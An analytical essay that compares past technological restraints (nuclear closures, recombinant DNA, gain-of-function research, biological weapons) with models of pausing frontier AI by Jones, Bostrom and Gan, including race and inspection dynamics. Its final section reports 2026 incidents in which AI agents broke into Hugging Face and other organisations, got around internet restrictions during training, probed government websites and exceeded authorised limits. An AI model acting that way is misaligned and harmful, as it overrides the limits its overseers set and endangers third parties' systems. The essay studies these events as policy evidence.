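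Other researchers have reached very different totals. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by a campaign group, estimates 24,000 deaths. It values the extra carbon dioxide at €74 billion, at €78 a tonne, which implies about 950 million tonnes. Both estimates work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes, close to the figure of about 30 from Jarvis and colleagues' working paper. The three sources therefore broadly agree on how deadly the replacement fuel was, but differ on how much of it Germany burned because of the phase-out and over how many years.

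That quantity is the weakest part of every estimate, because it depends on what else Germany would have built or closed. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out itself had encouraged more wind and solar power, their estimate of its cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Estimates become less reliable as the imagined Germany differs more from the real one. Jan Emblemsvåg claimed that keeping reactors open instead of expanding renewables so quickly would have saved about €600 billion. Fraunhofer ISI's *Critical response to the scientific article* dismissed that analysis as "not scientifically tenable".

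The reduced risk of an accident does not seem to justify the closures. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the closures at about $250 billion over 21 years and the cost of a Fukushima-scale accident at up to $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if, without them, Germany had a one-in-three chance of such an accident over that period. With the lower costs in the published version, the chance would still have to be somewhere between one in ten and one in four. The working paper cites an estimate that there is a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk is at most about a 1% chance over 21 years. An accident near a large German city might cost more than Fukushima did, but it would have to cost at least ten times as much for the closures to break even.

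### Japan after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. All of them had stopped by May 2012. Over the next four years, the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88%, and most of that fuel was imported and expensive. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied deaths from cold among people who could not afford enough heating.

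Neidell and colleagues compared regions of Japan that had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. Household electricity prices rose by 38% around Tokyo but by only about 15% in regions that had used almost no nuclear power. The researchers found that a 10% price rise reduced electricity use by about 3%, and that very cold hours killed more people when electricity cost more. They attribute 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. Because those cities hold 28% of the population, the researchers estimate more than 4,500 deaths across Japan.

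*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares the deaths from stopping nuclear production with those from the Fukushima accident itself. One projection puts the eventual deaths from radiation at 130, and a newspaper count attributes 1,232 deaths to the evacuation, many of them among frail and elderly people. In the original abstract, Neidell and colleagues concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. They left this claim out of the revised abstract but kept it in the published article.

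The claim depends on the national estimate, because the 1,280 deaths the researchers estimated directly are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation together. To get the national figure, they assume that the rest of the country has similar weather and responds to prices in the same way. But Sapporo, in the far north, has about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, compared with about 43 in the cities around Tokyo, and many northern households heat with kerosene. The main result holds when the researchers leave out the northern cities, which supports the mechanism more than the national total.

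The deaths from cold also shouldn't be compared with deaths from the 2011 accident, because closing reactors in 2012 could not prevent a meltdown that had already happened. The closures' benefit was a lower chance of another accident, so the deaths from cold should be compared with that. If each accident caused 1,362 deaths, the closures would have had to prevent more than three in four years to save 4,500 lives. A much worse accident was possible, but this comparison still counts heavily against keeping every reactor closed for years. It also omits deaths from the extra air pollution, which Neidell and colleagues did not estimate.

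### Experiments on genes and viruses

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Berg's group feared that common gut bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from tumour viruses out of the laboratory. As far as anyone knows, no scientist broke this moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with safety rules. Riskier experiments now needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them.

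Some researchers changed their plans under the official American rules that followed in 1976. The rules required the highest level of containment for cloning the human insulin gene, so in 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard took its experiment to Porton Down, a British government laboratory built for research on germ warfare. A rival team that included scientists from the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which was less strictly regulated, and produced human insulin that year. It went on sale to patients in 1982.

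No study estimates what would have happened without the moratorium. Scientists later found that most recombinant bacteria were much less dangerous than they had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s. The moratorium therefore probably prevented little harm, though nobody could have known this in 1974. It also held back little research, since it lasted about seven months and stopped only part of the field. Asilomar is good evidence that a small group of scientists can stop for a few months and agree on rules before companies have much money at stake. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could do so when facing a determined competitor.

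In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the American government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. The pause halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal.

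Here too, nobody has estimated what would have happened without the pause, but a rough estimate is possible. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory works on a dangerous, transmissible influenza virus. If the other eleven projects had each carried that risk for three years, stopping them avoided a 0.3% to 3% chance of a pandemic. This is probably too high, because some of the projects were on less transmissible viruses. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose team had made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, thought an accidental pandemic would take billions of years to happen, in which case the pause made almost no difference to the risk.

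The estimate also assumes that the work did not move elsewhere or continue under another description. The pause applied only to American federal funding, so foreign governments and private funders could carry on. Officials also had to decide which experiments it covered. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health judged that it did not cover a project the agency funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in which researchers attached the spike proteins of newly found bat coronaviruses to another bat virus. The agency has since said that those viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have been its source. Nobody has estimated how many vaccines or early warnings the pause prevented.

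### The treaty that one side broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, when President Nixon judged that it added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. They produced anthrax and smallpox as weapons and tried to make plague resistant to antibiotics.

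In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right under the Biological Weapons Convention to inspect the plant. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

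The treaty didn't stop the Soviet programme, and in one respect it may have made things worse, because a government that has to hide a programme can't warn the neighbours after an accident or let independent inspectors check the filters. But the treaty should be compared with a world that had no treaty, where the Soviet Union would almost certainly have had a programme anyway. What other countries would have done in that world matters more to the comparison.

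The treaty probably helped. Without it, other governments could have run biological weapons programmes openly, each training scientists who might later sell or spread what they knew. Almost every country has now joined, and many have made it a crime for their citizens to develop such weapons. Secrecy must also have made the Soviet programme slower and more expensive. When Pasechnik defected, American and British leaders could demand that Moscow keep a promise, which is easier than persuading a rival to give up a legal weapon.

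These effects are all plausible, but nobody has measured them. Nixon's decision shows that at least one major power would have stopped without a treaty, and others may have had little interest in weapons that are hard to control on a battlefield. The treaty still has no inspection system. Its members spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could catch a determined cheat.

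### Technologies that people have left alone

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts collects cases of lasting restraint in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. The project excludes technologies that failed because they were too expensive or nobody wanted them.

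Human reproductive cloning is probably an example of a technology that was restrained. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and about thirty years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Editing human genes in ways that children would inherit has been almost as rare. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Researchers have also done very little outdoor testing of methods for cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. A Harvard team called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from Sámi and environmental groups, and abandoned the project three years later.

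Some of this restraint may have done harm. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for such trials for Covid-19 in 2020, but the first one began only in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. An earlier trial might have saved many lives by making a vaccine available sooner, or very few if manufacturing capacity was what limited the supply.

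These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable. We can't infer from them how often restraint works, because AI Impacts finds its candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around, and its definition includes only technologies that people resisted. Some technologies are also more tempting than others. Few people would pay for a cloned child, whereas governments want new weapons and much cheaper industrial processes.

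### What separates the successes from the failures

Three conditions account for much of the difference between these restraints.

| Restraint | What replaced the activity | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Gases that do much less harm to ozone | Yes, by sampling the air | Nearly every country |
| German reactors | Mostly coal, imports and gas | Yes, reactors are hard to hide | One country |
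| Japanese reactors | Imported fossil fuels and less heating | Yes | One country |
| Recombinant DNA | The same work under safety rules | Partly, in a small and open field | Scientists worldwide |
| Gain-of-function research | Exempted, reclassified or foreign work | Only for federal grants | One government |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | Nearly every country, with secret violators |

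Governments largely kept to the Montreal Protocol, while the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty. Ease of detection explains this difference better than breadth of participation, since the weapons treaty has almost as many members. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and within about two years emissions had fallen again. Air monitoring could not have measured the Soviet stockpile of smallpox in the same way.

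A restraint can also be fully obeyed and still do harm. Germany closed its nuclear reactors, and anyone could check that they stayed closed, but coal plants replaced much of their output. Even when detection and participation are good enough to stop an activity, whether people are better off depends largely on what replaces it. The same closures would have caused far fewer deaths if Germany had first built enough clean power to replace the reactors, or had closed its coal plants before them.

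Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. Researchers study restraints that are famous or well documented, and electricity markets are much better documented than weapons laboratories. Most of the successes also involved technologies that were fairly easy to give up, since companies could sell other refrigerants and the United States under Nixon still had nuclear missiles.

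None of these cases tested whether a restraint can prevent extinction. The estimates count deaths from cancer, air pollution and cold, and most of these harms build up gradually enough for people to notice and correct a mistake. As Bostrom noted, even an imperfect ban can protect the ozone layer. The Soviet work on smallpox and plague is the case closest to an extinction risk. Western governments discovered its extent only because a scientist defected, seventeen years after the treaty opened for signature.

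## Would slowing frontier AI reduce the risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. We have to judge a slowdown of it mostly in advance, whereas we can judge past restraints partly by what followed them. Researchers therefore use models to compare a slowdown with what would happen without one. Their results differ mainly because some researchers count only people alive today while others count future generations, and because some assume that rivals would stop too.

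### Wealth against survival

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simplest model, AI raises everybody's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. A planner decides how many years to run it. Once the planner switches it off, consumption stays where it is and the danger disappears.

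The answer depends on v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Running AI for another year adds 10% to consumption but carries an expected loss of 1% of v, so the planner stops when v reaches 10. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, and it rises as people get richer because extra consumption becomes less valuable relative to life.

Again, how fast extra consumption loses value depends on γ. If γ is 1, v grows by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich, but they have run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so the planner stops after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4.4% risk.

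In a second model, Jones lets AI lengthen lives as well, and the planner accepts much more risk. Someone with a constant 1% chance of dying each year can expect to live another 100 years. If AI halved that chance, they could expect another 200, and if they cared only about the number of years, they would accept a one-time risk of death of up to 50% in exchange.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) is more cautious. It finds that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would spend a great deal to make AI safer, and might give up AI that can do all human work if some risk of extinction remained. The conclusion changes if wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer, as it does when γ is 1. Economists who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to develop such AI, because they differ on how much good extreme wealth would do.

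Jones's simplest AI model, like his Russian roulette model, treats stopping as perfectly safe. This ignores nuclear war, but the experts' estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war are tiny compared with 1% a year. A more serious omission is that the planner can't use a pause to make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses, and said that the corrected code favoured a pause for some input values.

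### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die first. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

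Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. This startling figure depends on the very long lives. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. It also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, so it is no guide to whether a delay of a few years is worthwhile.

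For that, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. His calculation resembles the break-even rule for a delay, with ordinary deaths in place of the standing hazard. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if AI is launched now and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rate is m₀ before the launch (2.5% a year) and m₁ after a successful one (0.07%). Waiting is worthwhile as long as

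r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the risk that safety work removes. The right side is the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, with a small allowance for the life people enjoy while they wait. Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
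| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Faster safety work can shorten the best delay because the work is finished sooner. If the work is very slow, waiting is usually pointless. In Bostrom's variations, the best delay is generally longer if people care less about distant years or dislike gambling with their lives. It is shorter if life after the launch is much better, or if the old, the sick and the poor are given extra weight, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

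These results assume a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom adopts it for this paper and leaves future generations to later work. Suppose instead that we count only extinction, the initial risk from AI is 50%, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If AI would also end a background extinction risk of 0.01% a year, the best delay is about 60 years instead of nine. Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* therefore supports a much longer delay on the same facts.

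### Swift to harbour

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after somebody builds the first artificial general intelligence, because researchers can then test that system in confinement and use it to help with their work, instead of practising on weaker systems. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns.

A short pause at that point would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier or later. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to build the system quickly, wait for a few months or years, and then deploy it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on their results. However, the tests he models can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a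 20% one.

Bostrom warns that a badly planned pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later when it would help. A ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into secret military programmes. A strong agency set up to enforce a pause could become oppressive, or a temporary halt could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he adds that the lead is currently only a few months, and that it is unclear who has it.

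In the newsletter post *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of their life expectancy. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom does not discuss.

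Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse, since Bostrom can tell critics that he only worked out what one moral view implies. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom states the limitation in his subtitle and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But readers can easily take a slogan about moving swiftly as advice, and they may remember it longer than the qualifications. The objection about consent is stronger. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would lengthen the patient's life on average, and developing frontier AI would be like operating on everybody at once.

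### What a year of safety research might buy

A slowdown would affect risk by changing how AI companies use their computing power, which Gan models directly. In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with half the computing power going to capability research and 5% to safety research. The probability of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is then 75%.

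Under a policy called "learn-then-replay", the company uses all its computers for safety research for the first year and does not develop its models. It then develops them along the original path, a year late. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. It can then follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety research.

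The policy is meant to keep the monthly danger within a set limit without delaying any advance by more than a year. It can do both if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes in the central case. The probability of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the central value. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, so someone else would have to fund the company during that time.

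A version that loses less value for customers relies on the central value for safety research productivity being right. The company learns for seven and a half months, customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk is again about 8%. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can satisfy both promises. The final model would need enough safety knowledge to cut its danger by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. Even with every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the central value, so the company would need about 17 of the 30 months available.

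These percentages are all estimates. Gan acknowledges that the 75%, the 18 months and the one-year limit on delay come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. He also notes that other estimates of the danger are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10%, the same proportional reduction in X would lower it to about 0.6%.

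The assumed productivity of safety research is even more doubtful. The AI Futures Project judged that a government cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors, would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a one-year pause and calculates that each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. We therefore cannot use the model to find out whether a year of safety research would work, because the model assumes that it would. It is more useful for comparing ways to spend the year.

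Gan's results on when to pause are in tension with Bostrom's advice. If safety research is always equally productive and its results stay useful, a year's pause is best at the very start, when it leaves a 15% risk. Starting later is clearly better only if stronger models make research more productive and early results also go out of date. In Gan's example, research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of any early knowledge is lost along the way. The best time to start is then month 9, but waiting until that point reduces the risk only from 30% to 27%.

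Bostrom and Gan disagree about timing partly because Bostrom, like McAleese, puts all the danger of AI at the launch, while Gan also counts the danger of operating a capable model. That danger is greatest near the end of development, roughly when Bostrom would pause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. This incident supports counting the danger before release.

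### Pauses without safety research

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause in which a company uses all its computers to serve customers. Gan finds that if such a pause lasts twelve months and nobody learns anything about safety during it, it still lowers the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points if it begins at once, but raises the probability if it begins after month 12.8.

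An early pause helps because the company keeps acquiring chips while it waits. The first model is not very dangerous, so keeping it in operation for a year adds only 0.03 to X. The extra computing power then gets the company through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.20. A late pause subtracts a similar amount but keeps a much more dangerous model in operation for a year. By the same formulas, a pause beginning in month 15 would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 83%.

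McAleese worries that chips will pile up during a pause, creating a hardware overhang (also called a compute overhang). Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause can backfire, because progress may be explosive when the pause ends, and society will not have had time to adapt to weaker systems. In the worst case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody can control them.

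Whether the overhang helps or harms depends on ζ, which measures how strongly danger responds to speed. Gan assumes that ζ is 1 for the danger of new steps, so taking them faster makes them no more dangerous overall. I calculate that if ζ were 2, the early pause would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78% instead of lowering it. Nobody has measured ζ, so we don't know whether a pause on AI research that lets chip production continue would raise or lower the risk.

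### Races between companies and countries

A company that slows down has to consider what its competitors will do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm shifts effort from safety to speed. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor help in some circumstances. But having fewer firms would concentrate power, which is the danger Buterin wants to avoid.

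Rival countries are harder to restrain because no government has authority over them. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that starts six months behind and would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower learns much of what it knows by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader can therefore pause alone, but not for much more than a year.

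The results depend heavily on what happens when one country reaches the final level of capability. In Gan's main case, the winner makes the world safe from both countries' systems, perhaps by intervening against the loser's. In the alternative case, the loser goes on to reach the same level and its systems remain dangerous.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
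|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 6.7% | 79% |
| The leader alone obeys a monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

The 6.7% is therefore promising for a mutual pause only if one country's success protects everybody. A mutual pause helps in both columns, but it can't by itself make a careless follower careful once the pause ends. The last row shows the risk of a government acting alone. The same limit reduces the danger from the leader's own AI if the calculation leaves out the follower. But when the follower is racing, the limit slows the leader just as the technology becomes most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up.

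A mutual pause also becomes harder to maintain as it goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. If it cheats after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the gap between the countries' models has not changed. This leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond, so inspections must become more frequent and more expensive.

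In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries accept inspections only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. A three-year pause stops meeting this condition after month 18.9. A two-year pause could just survive on these figures, because a country that began cheating in the last seven months or so could not catch up before the planned restart. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would hold until nearly the end of the three years, and if they cost twice as much, it could not begin. Also stopping the growth of computing power would keep the catch-up time from shrinking, but inspectors would then have to find hidden chip factories as well as hidden research.

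More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the assumed cost of inspections. Gan also chose, without evidence, how much governments value winning, cooperating and surviving. When he replaces the game's risks with the more severe ones in his own scenario, the agreement holds only between months 6 and 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a rival cheat than restart its programme, so threatening to restart would not deter cheating.

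### The proposals and pauses of 2026

Besides the pause for customers, *How to Pace the US Frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) suggests reserving at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, making companies do their research with models nine months old, or capping the existential risk from each company at about 1% a month. The cap on risk is the most directly connected with safety, but somebody has to measure the risk first. Inspectors could more easily check how a company uses its computers, although Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research.

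Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety work and testing. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Outsiders should therefore learn more about dangerous models than they otherwise would, but the pace will change only if a company stops when the evaluators find a problem.

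The companies' actual pauses were responses to accidents. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company wrote that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

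OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

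It is hard to say how much these pauses delayed AI development. OpenAI might have lost two weeks in August, or almost nothing if it used the time and the computers for other research. Its competitors carried on, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. Both models would probably have appeared anyway, so they are weak evidence of leakage, but they do show that a pause at one company did not stop frontier AI from advancing.

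The pauses may still have reduced the risk from the systems involved. If agents are escaping their restrictions, switching them off prevents further escapes while the restrictions are repaired. Without the pauses, training would have continued for more weeks with known faults, so the benefit doesn't depend on the company falling behind its rivals. The repairs may not have lasted, however. The September incident happened less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, though it may have involved a different weakness.

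A two-week pause would do little to reduce the larger danger. If it added two weeks of safety research at Gan's assumed rate, it would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73.6%. The harm from the delay would also be small, even for people alive today. About 2.4 million people die of ordinary causes in two weeks. Even if AI would have prevented all those deaths, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points.

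These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work quickly when its own systems misbehave in public, but not that companies would stop before a danger had caused an accident, stay stopped for a year, or stop when a rival was about to overtake them. Semafor reported that in February 2026, before these pauses, Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over rivals.

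Opponents of slowing down question whether the whole industry needs to act. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that industry-wide action was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Voluntary delays can work when the danger is obvious and would harm the company that ignores it. They are less likely to work for a small chance of a global catastrophe, because a company would suffer only a tiny part of the harm but bear all its own losses from waiting.

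President Trump objected on national grounds, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Agreements Have a Clock* gives his argument some support, because in its model badly designed restraint by one country can increase the total danger. But in the same model a well-designed pause by one country is much safer than a race, and a longer mutual pause is safer still. In September the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Officials could use these to warn each other about accidents, but neither gives anyone the right to count chips or inspect data centres, which a mutual pause would need.
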